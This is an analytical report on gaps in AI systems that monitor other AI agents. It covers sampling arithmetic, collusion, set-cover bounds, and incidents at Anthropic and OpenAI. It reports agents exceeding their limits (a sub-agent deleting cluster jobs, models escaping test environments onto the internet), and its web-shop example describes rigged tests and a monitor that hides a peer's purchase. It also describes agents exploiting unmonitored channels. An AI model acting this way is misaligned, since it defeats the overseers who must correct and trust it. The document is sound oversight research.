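# Coverage Gaps in Networks of AI Systems That Monitor One Another

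## What is a coverage gap when AI systems monitor one another?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (a system trained on text that answers in text) to run commands, edit files, send messages and call other software, often for many steps in a row with little human help. Companies now run such agents in groups. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists agents that schedule cloud operations, write and execute code, manage financial workflows and direct one another. The people responsible for these systems rely mostly on other AI models to detect when an agent does something harmful. A coverage gap is an important behaviour that none of those models is in a position to catch.

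A model that does this checking is called a monitor. In practice, it reads a transcript, which is the step-by-step record of an agent's messages, commands and often its written reasoning, and returns a score or raises a flag. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the usual arrangement at the leading AI companies. Monitors flag suspicious transcripts after the agent has acted, and human reviewers then decide which flags deserve a response.

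Developers use AI systems to monitor other AI systems because there is too much material for people to read. In March 2026 the trade publication IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI's monitor had gone through tens of millions of coding trajectories in five months. (A trajectory is one agent's run at a task from start to finish.) Even ten million would come to more than 400,000 a week. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, researchers read on the order of 50 trajectories a week by hand, according to the company's April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. The two companies' figures aren't exactly comparable, but hiring more readers could not close a gap of several thousand to one. Outside investigators also have too much to read. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how two outside research groups examined a single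 security incident at OpenAI. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyze, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000.

Machine reading also takes computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of what the monitored activity uses. Developers therefore tend to run monitors that need little computing power widely and keep the strong ones for the activity they judge riskiest, as Charnock and colleagues note. On some streams a monitor reads only a sample, and the sampling rate (the fraction it reads) can be well under one per cent.

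A monitor can also break down, misjudge a case or be deceived, so something has to check the monitor. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) borrows one answer from financial regulation, which is to use a separate class of overseer agents with no stake in the task. Another answer is mutual monitoring, in which the members of a network, including the monitors, check one another. This is appealing because the agents don't have to be perfect. According to Anthropic, an agent that misbehaves only very rarely can help supervise others, provided that its failures are independent of theirs.

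GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published information about this kind of monitoring. Both describe something closer to a chain, in which models check agents and people check the flags. Parts of the mutual arrangement do exist. Anthropic used Claude models extensively to grade, score and monitor Mythos Preview, which is itself a Claude model. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed technical standard, has monitors report whether they are still running, so that a coordinator can confine the agents that a stalled monitor was watching. This would detect a monitor that has stopped, but not one that keeps running and misreads what the agents are doing.

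A monitoring graph is a diagram of such a network, with one point per system and an arrow from each monitor to each system it checks. The graph doesn't show how much of a system's activity each monitor receives. A monitor's view is the part of the network's activity it receives, and two monitors of the same agent can have quite different views. In the pipeline Anthropic described in April, one monitor received only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, while another also received the material the agent was responding to. If someone had planted a malicious instruction in a document the agent opened, only the second monitor would have received the document.

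### Three steps from a behaviour to a report

Before anybody can respond to a harmful behaviour, three things have to go right. The behaviour has to enter some monitor's view, the monitor has to recognise it as harmful, and the monitor has to report it. Charnock and colleagues split the monitoring inside AI companies along nearly the same lines, into coverage, accuracy, and escalation and review. For one monitor, the chance of a report is a product:

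$$P(\text{report}) = P(\text{in view}) \times P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{in view}) \times P(\text{reported} \mid \text{recognised})$$

A monitor that succeeds 90% of the time at each of the three steps reports 73% of harmful behaviours. If it always fails at one step, it reports none, however well it does at the other two. A more capable monitor therefore still misses behaviour that never reaches it, and showing it more behaviour doesn't help if it has agreed not to report it.

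Sampling lowers the first factor but not to zero, so it is a milder problem than a channel that no monitor receives. If a monitor reads one trajectory in twenty, chosen at random, a behaviour that recurs in sixty trajectories has about a 95% chance of being seen at least once. A single irreversible act has a 5% chance. If no monitor receives the channel, the chance is zero however often the behaviour recurs.

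*The Two Boundaries* (2026) makes a more pessimistic argument about the first step. If a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can affect the world, and the agent takes hundreds or thousands of actions per task, the monitor is likely to miss at least one action. Over a hundred independent actions, the chance is about 63%. The arithmetic is right, but it gives the chance of missing any action, not a harmful one. If one action in the hundred is harmful and its route is random, the monitor has a 1% chance of missing it. The pessimism is better founded where an agent can work out which routes are uncovered and deliberately use them.

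### Five agents that check one another

A small example helps distinguish the different failures. Five agents run a web shop. A plans the work, B writes code, C tests it, D deploys it and E pays the bills. All five post in a shared project channel and read everything the others post there. Each also reads the complete command log of one other agent: A reads B's log, B reads C's, C reads D's, D reads E's, and E reads A's. Every agent therefore has four monitors, and the monitoring graph has all twenty possible arrows between agents.

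Five things go wrong in one week. Each row of the table is a behaviour, and each column is an agent acting as a monitor.

| Behaviour | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlogged deletion: B deletes the shop's backups through the hosting company's web page, which leaves no trace in B's log | not in view | acts | not in view | not in view | not in view |
| Switched-off check: D disables a permission check | not in view | not in view | recognises and reports | acts | not in view |
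| Rigged tests: C posts tests that cannot fail and announces that the code has passed | in view, not recognised | in view, not recognised | acts | in view, not recognised | in view, not recognised |
| Split leak: A copies the customer list into a folder, and D opens that folder to the public | acts | not in view | receives D's half | acts | receives A's half |
| Private purchase: E buys computing time for itself and D, and D agrees to keep quiet | not in view | not in view | not in view | recognises, stays silent | acts |

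Only the switched-off check leads to a report, and that report depends on a single monitor, C. If C stalls that afternoon or misjudges the command, no other monitor can make up for it.

The unlogged deletion runs through an unseen channel. A reads every line of B's log, but it can't find the deletion there, however capable a monitor it is, because B's log doesn't include it.

All four monitors receive the rigged tests through the common channel. A careful reader could tell from the text that the tests cannot fail, but all four monitors take them for routine. This is a shared blind spot, meaning a behaviour that several monitors receive and none recognises. A fifth monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the other four, and whether AI monitors do so has to be measured. People have blind spots of this kind too. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of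 OpenAI, a team at the company noticed as early as May that agents on unrelated tasks were writing to one another on an improvised message board, but did not grasp at the time what this meant.

In the split leak, no monitor makes a mistake. E receives a record of A copying a list into a folder, which looks like a backup. C receives a record of D opening a folder, which D does every day. Only somebody with both records can tell that customer data is now public, and nobody has both. A and D need not have intended anything. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same structure in the screens on which people approve agents' actions. Each agent's screen shows its own tools, and no screen shows the whole chain. A language model brainstormed their catalogue of threats and an expert checked the results, so the catalogue is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it does. *Risks and Controls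 for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the idea across companies. A firm may see everything its own agents do and still miss a pattern they form with other firms' agents.

The parts of a harmful act can also happen at different times. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary on the company's document of that name, relays Anthropic's statement that it has seen attackers use compromised accounts against its customers, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. The remedy was to keep records for longer, which is much easier than getting rival firms to pool theirs.

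The private purchase is the only case of collusion in the table. Collusion means that monitors and monitored systems act together against the rules, for example by withholding reports. D saw the purchase and recognised it, but did not report it because D had a deal with E.

Private communication alone does not amount to collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) gives colluding agents a private channel, but it also includes groups that use such a channel honestly and agents that refuse an instruction to collude. A detector that flags these cases has found secrecy or temptation rather than collusion. A missing report does not prove collusion either. GovAI points out that later filters can discard a transcript that a monitor has already flagged. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags on faulty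 training environments as false alarms. In both cases, the third step fails without any collusion.

From outside, the rigged tests and the private purchase look the same, since four monitors report nothing in one case and the only informed monitor reports nothing in the other. Distinguishing them requires evidence beyond the monitors' own reports. Anthropic faced this problem when it used Claude models to score a Claude model. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose by random sampling, text searches and other methods that did not depend on the models' scores. They found few important misses and no warning signs of deliberate tampering. The independently chosen transcripts are the stronger evidence, because a scorer covering for another model would not have flagged the incriminating ones. Anthropic also staged scenarios that might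 lead a monitor to overlook another copy's bad behaviour, and saw nothing concerning. It describes those tests as small and probably not very realistic, and another Claude model did most of the grading.

### Why monitoring every agent is not enough

The notion of a coverage gap can be made exact. Write $v_m(b)$ for everything that monitor $m$ receives when behaviour $b$ takes place. A harmful behaviour $b$ is a coverage gap if, for every monitor $m$, there is some harmless behaviour $h$ with

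$$v_m(b) = v_m(h).$$

For the unlogged deletion, $h$ is B doing nothing, because A's view is the same either way. For the split leak, $h$ differs between monitors. It is a routine backup for E and a routine publication for C, so the leak shows only when somebody compares the two records. The rigged tests are not a coverage gap in this sense, because no honest set of tests would have the same text, and the monitor simply misread them. Real views are noisier than in the equation, and a stronger model may pick up a faint trace that a weaker one cannot use, so the border between a gap and a blind spot shifts somewhat as monitors improve. The distinction still matters in practice because better monitors can fix a blind spot, while closing a true gap requires changing what the monitors receive.

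A network can monitor every agent and still miss harmful behaviour. An agent is monitored if at least one arrow in the graph points to it, but a harmful behaviour is monitored only if at least one monitor receives enough information to tell it from a harmless one. In the web shop, all four agents are monitored, but the deletion and the leak are not. The deletion is missed because monitoring B reveals only some of what B does. The leak is missed because it involves more than one agent, so monitoring A or D alone could not reveal all of it. Existing tools are particularly weak on failures like the leak. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) found that most software for observing groups of agents analyses each agent separately and overlooks failures of the whole system.

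A coverage percentage has to be read with the same care, because it depends on what someone chose to count. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) gives a constructed example with three risky steps, of which the monitor scored one, so coverage is 33%. If the team counts only the two steps that change something as risky, coverage of the same run falls to zero, because the monitor scored neither. A different choice could just as easily have raised the figure. Even 100% coverage would show only that the monitor returned a score for each step on the list. The paper states explicitly that this does not establish what the monitor received or whether it judged correctly.

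Anyone who runs such a network has to decide how to find the gaps, since the monitors' own records do not reveal them, and whether to close them all. The web shop could let every agent read every log, including the hosting company's, which would expose both the deletion and the leak. But an agent could also use those logs to check that a colleague is keeping its side of a bargain, and D and E already have one. Complete coverage may therefore increase the risk of collusion, and it is not clear that the benefit outweighs that risk.

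## Where has the monitoring of AI agents left gaps in practice?

Anthropic and OpenAI are the two companies that publish details of their monitoring, and Anthropic has disclosed more. Its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) covers events up to 15 July 2026 and has an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of Claude. OpenAI has published a much higher coverage figure than Anthropic's, but only for coding. Both companies had incidents in 2026 that their monitors did not stop, and these incidents show more about the gaps than the coverage figures do.

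### How much Anthropic's monitors read

Anthropic's offline monitors, which run after the agent has acted, are of the two kinds described earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 reads only what the agent writes (its completions), and Claude Opus 4.8 also reads the prompts.

The share of traffic they read varies widely. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the company's description in condensed form in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and the security writer's commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the same rates. In these rates, "extended thinking" means reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A "scaffold" is the software that lets a model run commands and work through a task in steps, and a "tool call" is a request to run one of those commands.

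| Internal traffic | What the monitor receives | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from the most common agent scaffolds | Completion only | All |
| Other completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a large impact, from the most common coding scaffolds | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
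| All traffic | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, not consistently |

The second monitor also reads everything that the completion-only monitor flags.

The "all" in the first row is limited to most internal users, completions with extended thinking, and the most common scaffolds. Anthropic also leaves some non-coding use out of offline monitoring, though it logs most of that traffic. The company says its setup covers large amounts of agent use, but not all.

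Anthropic reads potentially high-impact tool calls at 125 times the rate of other tool-using traffic. This is a sensible use of limited computing power if the company can predict where harm is likely. Protection is weaker where the company predicts wrongly, and at least one of the failures described below happened on a platform that Anthropic had not counted as a risk.

The monitors look for deception of users, sabotage of the assigned task, weakened security, attempts to make agents harder to observe, and anything that contributes to one of eight routes to catastrophe Anthropic has identified. In the same newsletter, thezvi proposes that they also flag any action they cannot explain, since a strange transcript may be worth reading even if it proves harmless. This would cause more false alarms, but it would also give human readers a chance to notice problems that nobody had listed.

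Investigators can go back and search unread traffic once they learn what to look for, but only if the company logged it. A single coverage percentage doesn't show how much of the unread traffic was logged, which mattered a lot in the incidents.

### What a sampling rate can catch

Suppose an agent leaves $k$ bad records, and a monitor reads each record independently with probability $s$. The chance that it reads none of them is $(1-s)^k$, so the chance that it reads at least one is

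$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-s)^k.$$

Here is what the formula gives for Anthropic's four sampling rates.

| Share read | 1 bad record | 10 bad records | 100 bad records | Bad records needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 94% | nearly 100% | 3 |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | 14 |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | about 346 |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | about 3,466 |

Even the lowest sampling rate is enough to catch a habit that is common across the company. With fifteen thousand bad records, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will be read. A single destructive command, however, would almost certainly go unread. The newsletter argues for giving every output a small random chance of being read, however harmless it looks, so that no kind of use is entirely unmonitored. The arithmetic supports this only for behaviour that recurs often.

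The formula also assumes that the monitor samples each record independently. Records come in sessions, and a monitor can instead sample whole sessions and read each in full. The chance of reading a bad record then depends on how many sessions contain one. At a 0.2% sampling rate, the chance of reading any of 100 bad records stays at 18% if they lie in 100 different sessions, but falls to 0.2% if they all lie in one.

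On average, the monitor reads the same number of bad records under both methods ($sk$, or 0.2 in this example), even though that result makes whole-session sampling look worse. Separate draws tend to find one bad record without the records around it, while whole-session sampling usually misses the session but occasionally captures all of its records.

The choice between sampling single records and sampling whole sessions depends on whether one record is enough to recognise the problem. If two records look harmless separately but damning together, a monitor that samples records independently at a rate of $s$ = 0.2% reads both with probability $s^2$, or one in 250,000. A monitor that samples whole sessions at the same rate reads both one time in 500, provided that they belong to the same session. In the web shop's split leak, the records were in different sessions because A copied the customer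 list and D opened the folder. If sessions are sampled independently, the chance of reading both is again one in 250,000. To do better, the monitor would have to sample by project or by shared folder and read the records of all the agents involved together.

Anthropic's prompt-and-completion monitor falls between the two methods. An agent's prompt usually contains the conversation so far, so a monitor that samples one record late in a session also receives much of what came before. At a 25% sampling rate, an action followed by nine more eligible tool calls has about a 94% chance of reaching the monitor, if the later prompts still include it. The monitor samples only a quarter of the impactful calls, but according to the security writer's commentary, it receives roughly half of the tokens (the word fragments that models process) from agent scaffolds. The repeated context in prompts may be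 part of the reason.

All of this concerns whether a record enters a monitor's view. The monitor still has to recognise it, and the flag has to survive whatever comes next. If a bad record that a monitor reads has probability $q$ of reaching a human, the chance that a human receives at least one becomes

$$1-(1-sq)^k.$$

Anthropic's researchers read roughly 50 flagged trajectories a week, after a second stage has removed common false alarms. According to thezvi, this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true ones. If the monitor reads 0.2% of records and the second stage removes half of the true flags, 100 bad records have a 9.5% chance of producing a report, even if the monitor recognises every bad record it reads.

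Some filter of this kind is probably unavoidable, because 185 times as many false alarms would overwhelm the people reading them. Random losses would also be tolerable for behaviour that recurs. But the filter could consistently discard a particular kind of misbehaviour, a more serious possibility that the newsletter raises too. In that case $q$ is zero for that kind, and repetition doesn't make it any more likely to be caught.

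### What OpenAI's 99.9% leaves out

In March 2026 OpenAI stated that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. At that rate the sampling problem nearly disappears, since even a single bad record has a 99.9% chance of being monitored. The unmonitored share can still amount to many records. If OpenAI measures the share in trajectories, 10,000 out of every ten million go unmonitored. These may not be a random selection. If they come mostly from one team or tool, agents working there are much less likely to be monitored than the average implies.

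The larger question is what the figure is a percentage of. Coding traffic, taken literally, does not include agents that browse the web, answer messages or manage purchases. It may not include evaluations, in which developers test what a model can do, or training runs, even when the model writes code in them. If OpenAI computes the figure from its logs, any unlogged use is missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

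Rein and Kaufman of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, set out partly to estimate what share of OpenAI's agent activity its monitors read before a later expansion (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). They estimated that the monitors covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agentic traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

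The two figures could both be accurate. They describe different months, and if coding made up 85% of agent activity and OpenAI monitored nothing else, 99.9% coverage of coding would be about 85% coverage of all agent activity. But someone who saw only the March figure would think that just 0.1% went unmonitored, when the share for agent activity more broadly may have been between 6% and 25%.

An incident at OpenAI in July shows another way a percentage of traffic can mislead. Models escaped a sealed test environment during an evaluation, and the episode led to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Agents had also been exchanging notes through a shared cache, a store of temporary files that several programs can use. People could see at least some of the agents' messages, and the OpenAI team mentioned earlier did see some in May. But this doesn't show that an automated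 monitor received the cache, let alone that it would have understood what the notes were for.

Even a monitor that read every transcript might have missed the exchange because, as in the split leak, each step looks routine on its own. One agent saves a file and another opens it. To recognise a conversation, the monitor would need both agents' transcripts together, or the contents of the cache with a record of which agent wrote what. A company can therefore read nearly 100% of its transcripts and still miss a channel that connects its agents. For a network of agents, a list of the places where they can leave information for one another, showing which of them a monitor reads, would be more informative than that percentage.

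### Failures that came to light in other ways

One incident in Anthropic's Risk Report closely resembles the web shop's unlogged deletion. According to the security writer's commentary, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use, and its offline monitors did not cover it. Because of old instructions, the agent started sub-agents (helpers that each handle part of a task) that ran without the usual permission checks. No monitor covered the sub-agents either, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs (programs running or waiting to run on the cluster).

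Staff learned of the deletion from the damage it caused, because there was no monitoring record to warn them. Anthropic believes that the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but acknowledges that it can't confirm this without a record. An honest error and a deliberate deletion would call for quite different responses, and the company has to choose between them based on what it thinks is plausible.

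Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have kept the sub-agents from running without permission checks. These controls are a better remedy for this kind of harm than more offline monitoring, because a monitor that read the command an hour later could have explained the deletion but not prevented it. According to the commentary, offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters when the Risk Report came out.

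A second failure involved people's use of models rather than agents' actions, but here too a monitor was producing no alerts, which looked like good news. Anthropic uses automatic filters called classifiers to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on the company's human feedback platforms for eleven months, between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors use those platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. The vendors that supplied the contractors had vetted them, but Anthropic had not.

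The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags. Reviewers would therefore have received no flags however the contractors behaved, so the platform met the definition of a coverage gap. Nobody could have noticed a drop in flags either, because the classifiers had never run there. A planted test case, a known bad example inserted to check whether a monitor catches it, would probably have exposed the problem quickly.

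Unlike in the case of the deleted jobs, the raw transcripts still existed. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message that people had sent during those months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people played attackers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the exercise transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had potential for both harmful and legitimate use.

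Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises harmful biology in ordinary conversation. Anthropic also concluded that the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about, and it retroactively raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". Its February report had not considered the feedback platforms a possible source of risk, so no coverage figure based on that report's list of risks would have revealed the gap.

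In a third case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during its cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner's misconfigured test environment had connected them to the internet. According to a follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident then known dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

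According to the letter, nothing in the company's response suggests that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic conceded much of this on 31 August, when it wrote that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

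The commentary on the Risk Report makes the doubtful claim that all the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's raised risk rating occurred in the internal traffic that the company samples at 0.2%. The same commentary says the main reason for the new rating was tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, whose transcripts Anthropic had not yet reviewed. The sampling rate for internal traffic has little bearing on an outside tester's transcripts.

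The July review also had a gap. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used AI agents to search for transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found roughly 141,000 but missed a set in which Claude also had access. Staff found that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. The review had missed this incident because the search did not return the transcript, not because a reader misjudged it.

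Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of sub-agents. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is much stronger evidence than the July review, mainly because it relied less on guessing where to look. Finding the four known incidents again is only a modest check on the scan's accuracy, because a scan that caught half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen.

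As far as the disclosures show, none of these problems came to light because a monitor flagged the behaviour at the time. Staff noticed missing jobs, another company's announcement prompted a review, and an outside evaluator's request led to the discovery of the fourth incident. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 an outside tip also alerted Anthropic that contractors had used an improperly obtained access key to reach its models. Monitors may have caught other problems that never became case studies. If a monitor had flagged the deletion in time, for example, it would probably have been just one of that week's 50 trajectories. Disclosed incidents are therefore a poor basis for estimating how much of all misbehaviour monitors miss, though they are good evidence of where the gaps lie.

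### Changes since the summer, and what outsiders can check

Anthropic had already listed better internal monitoring coverage as a goal in its April risk update. According to its 31 August account, it extended offline monitoring that month to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It also built a real-time classifier for evaluations that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access. A similar classifier now runs in higher-risk training environments. Anthropic is also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which is directly relevant to the deleted jobs.

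The account gives no percentage for "most other" and no new sampling rates. The change for outside evaluators is easier to assess. Anthropic has asked them to monitor a model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout each test, using a monitor that has been told what the exercise permits. Network activity is valuable because the record of it doesn't depend on what the model believes or writes. A transcript from one of the disclosed tests could read like a simulation throughout because the instructions had described one, but a record of connections to real outside addresses would have contradicted it.

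Anthropic's longer-term goal is an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development activity and uses AI to analyse them. According to thezvi's newsletter, Anthropic is not close to this, and reaching it would not be enough. Both points seem right, but the logs would be worth having even if the analysis were mediocre. Complete logs would have let Anthropic find out why its sub-agent deleted the jobs.

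OpenAI's response in August emphasised containment more. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes tighter isolation, network access and permissions across the company's research systems, and a pause in its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). These measures don't by themselves reveal more of an unseen agent's behaviour, but they limit what it can do. This makes some monitoring gaps less dangerous, which may take fewer resources than closing them.

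Outsiders have had limited means of checking any of this. In October, three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's case that its models pose little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that comes from a model's own aims or reasoning. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of that report, and the researchers describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The researchers tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the safeguards and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

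The review's most important finding here is that Anthropic withheld examples from the public version that led the METR researchers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 review the draft, and The Next Web reports that this review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". A Claude model's opinion of a report about Claude models would be weak evidence alone, but this one is more credible because it criticised the company that commissioned it, and because the METR researchers also had reason to be sceptical of the public version.

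Companies have good reasons to keep some details private, since knowing exactly which activity is unmonitored would help anyone who wanted to exploit it. But they could still publish much more useful figures. A coverage percentage would be far more informative alongside an estimate of all agent activity, including the part that nobody logs. Companies could also state whether they sample single records or whole sessions, how many correct flags their later filters discard, and how each known failure was discovered. If failures are discovered year after year through damage, tips and other companies' announcements, the monitors are probably missing a good deal, regardless of how much traffic they read.

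## How many monitors does complete coverage need, and how are holes found?

The known gaps at Anthropic and OpenAI were found mostly through damage, tips and outside requests. To find gaps earlier, a company would have to work out which behaviours its monitors can catch and where another monitor would help most. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied very similar problems since the 1970s, mainly for guards in buildings and sensors scattered over a field. Their results give exact numbers, but depend on assumptions that AI monitors only partly meet.

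### Choosing monitors from a list

The simplest version starts with a list of harmful behaviours. For each candidate monitor, the company writes down which of these behaviours the monitor could distinguish from harmless ones. The company then looks for the smallest group of monitors that together catch everything on the list. Computer scientists call this the set cover problem.

Suppose the owner of the web shop is choosing among three dedicated monitors. The hosting monitor reads the hosting company's records, the command monitor reads the command logs of all five agents, and the office monitor reads the project channel, e-mail and payments.

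| Behaviour | Hosting monitor | Command monitor | Office monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the backups through the hosting web page | yes | no | no |
| Disabling a permission check | yes | yes | no |
| Starting an unapproved server | yes | yes | no |
| Rigging the tests so that they cannot fail | no | yes | yes |
| E-mailing the customer list to an outsider | no | yes | yes |
| Buying computing time privately | no | no | yes |

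The usual method is the greedy algorithm, which at each step adds the monitor that catches the most behaviours not yet caught. Here it starts with the command monitor, which catches four. No single monitor catches both of the remaining behaviours, the deleted backups and the private purchase, so the algorithm ends up with all three monitors. The hosting and office monitors would have been enough, since they catch three behaviours each without overlap and so cover all six, which means the mistake was choosing the command monitor first.

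There is a limit to how badly this can go. Say the list has $n$ behaviours and the best possible group has $k$ monitors. Whatever is still uncaught at some step, those $k$ monitors could catch all of it between them, so at least one of them catches at least $1/k$ of it. The greedy choice does at least as well. After $t$ steps the number of uncaught behaviours is therefore at most

$$n\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^t < n\,e^{-t/k}.$$

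Once $t$ reaches $k \ln n$, fewer than one behaviour remains uncovered, so all of them are covered. The greedy algorithm therefore needs at most about $\ln n$ times as many monitors as the best group.

A more careful analysis in *An estimation of the greedy algorithm's accuracy for a set cover problem* (2018) gives slightly better numbers, with the worst-case ratio between $\ln n - \ln\ln n - 0.31$ and $\ln n - \ln\ln n + 0.78$. For a list of 1,000 behaviours, that is between 4.7 and 5.8, so if ten monitors would be enough, the greedy algorithm might pick as many as 57.

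No fast method is likely to guarantee a much better result on every list. Feige, in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*, proved this under a somewhat unusual assumption about hard problems. Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, then showed that improving on the factor of $\ln n$ by any fixed percentage is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for doing so would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

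I don't think these limits matter much for a single company. They concern the worst possible lists, and with 20 candidate monitors there are only about a million possible groups, so a computer can try them all. The logarithm also overstates the number of monitors needed when many monitors can catch each behaviour. *Fractional coverings, greedy coverings, and rectifier networks* gives a bound that accounts for this.

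If each of 1,000 behaviours appears in at least a fifth of the candidate views, the bound in *Fractional coverings, greedy coverings, and rectifier networks* (2015) shows that 32 monitors or fewer can cover them all, however many candidates there are. Behaviours that hardly any monitor can catch are the ones that drive up the number needed.

Often the budget comes first, and the company wants to catch as much as it can with a fixed number of monitors. The same reasoning shows that $k$ greedy choices catch at least a fraction

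$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^k$$

of what the best $k$ monitors would catch. For two monitors this is 75%. In the web shop, two greedy choices catch five of the six behaviours, or 83%. As $k$ grows, the guarantee falls towards $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, and *Approximation thresholds for combinatorial optimization problems* lists that as the best fraction any efficient method can guarantee.

Typical results may be better than the worst case. *On the Average-Case Performance of Greedy for Maximum Coverage* (2026) finds that the greedy algorithm beats $1 - 1/e$ on average by some fixed margin in a random model where every set has the same size. This is only mildly reassuring, because real monitors' views are far from random, since many come from the same few logs.

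The percentage of listed behaviours caught is also a poor measure when an agent can look for the ones that are missed. The greedy pair in the web shop misses either the deleted backups or the private purchase, and the owner would surely rather miss the purchase. Weighting each behaviour by the harm it could do accounts for this difference, and the 63% guarantee still holds for the weighted total. Weighting doesn't help much if an agent knows which behaviours nobody catches and chooses among them.

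Set cover assumes that a group of monitors catches exactly what its members catch separately. The split leak violates this assumption, because only a monitor with both records can catch the leak. A monitor for either record alone adds nothing to the count, so the greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing it. The guarantees above depend on diminishing returns, but here the second record adds more coverage than the first. The owner could add combined views to the list of candidates, but 20 records can be combined in about a million ways, so in practice somebody has to guess which records belong together.

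### Guards that must also see one another

Without any further structure, a list of $n$ behaviours might need $n$ monitors, one for each. Physical space is more forgiving, because a guard who can see two places can usually see a good deal between them. In 1973 Victor Klee asked how many guards are enough to watch every point of an art gallery with $n$ straight walls. The guards stand still and can look in every direction, but not through walls. Václav Chvátal proved two years later that $\lfloor n/3 \rfloor$ guards are always enough and sometimes necessary. (The brackets mean rounding down.)

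Steve Fisk's proof from 1978 is short enough to give here:

1. Draw straight lines between corners until they divide the gallery into triangles.
2. Colour the corners of one triangle red, blue and green. A neighbouring triangle shares two of these corners, so its third corner takes the remaining colour. Continue until every corner has a colour. The gallery has no pillars or courtyards, so the triangles branch like a tree and this procedure never runs into a contradiction.
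3. Put a guard at every corner of the rarest colour. Every triangle has a corner of that colour, and a guard at the corner of a triangle sees all of it.

Each of the $n$ corners has one of three colours, so the least common colour appears at most $\lfloor n/3 \rfloor$ times. Some galleries need this many guards. In a comb-shaped gallery with $\lfloor n/3 \rfloor$ long teeth, no guard can see to the end of two teeth, so each tooth needs its own guard.

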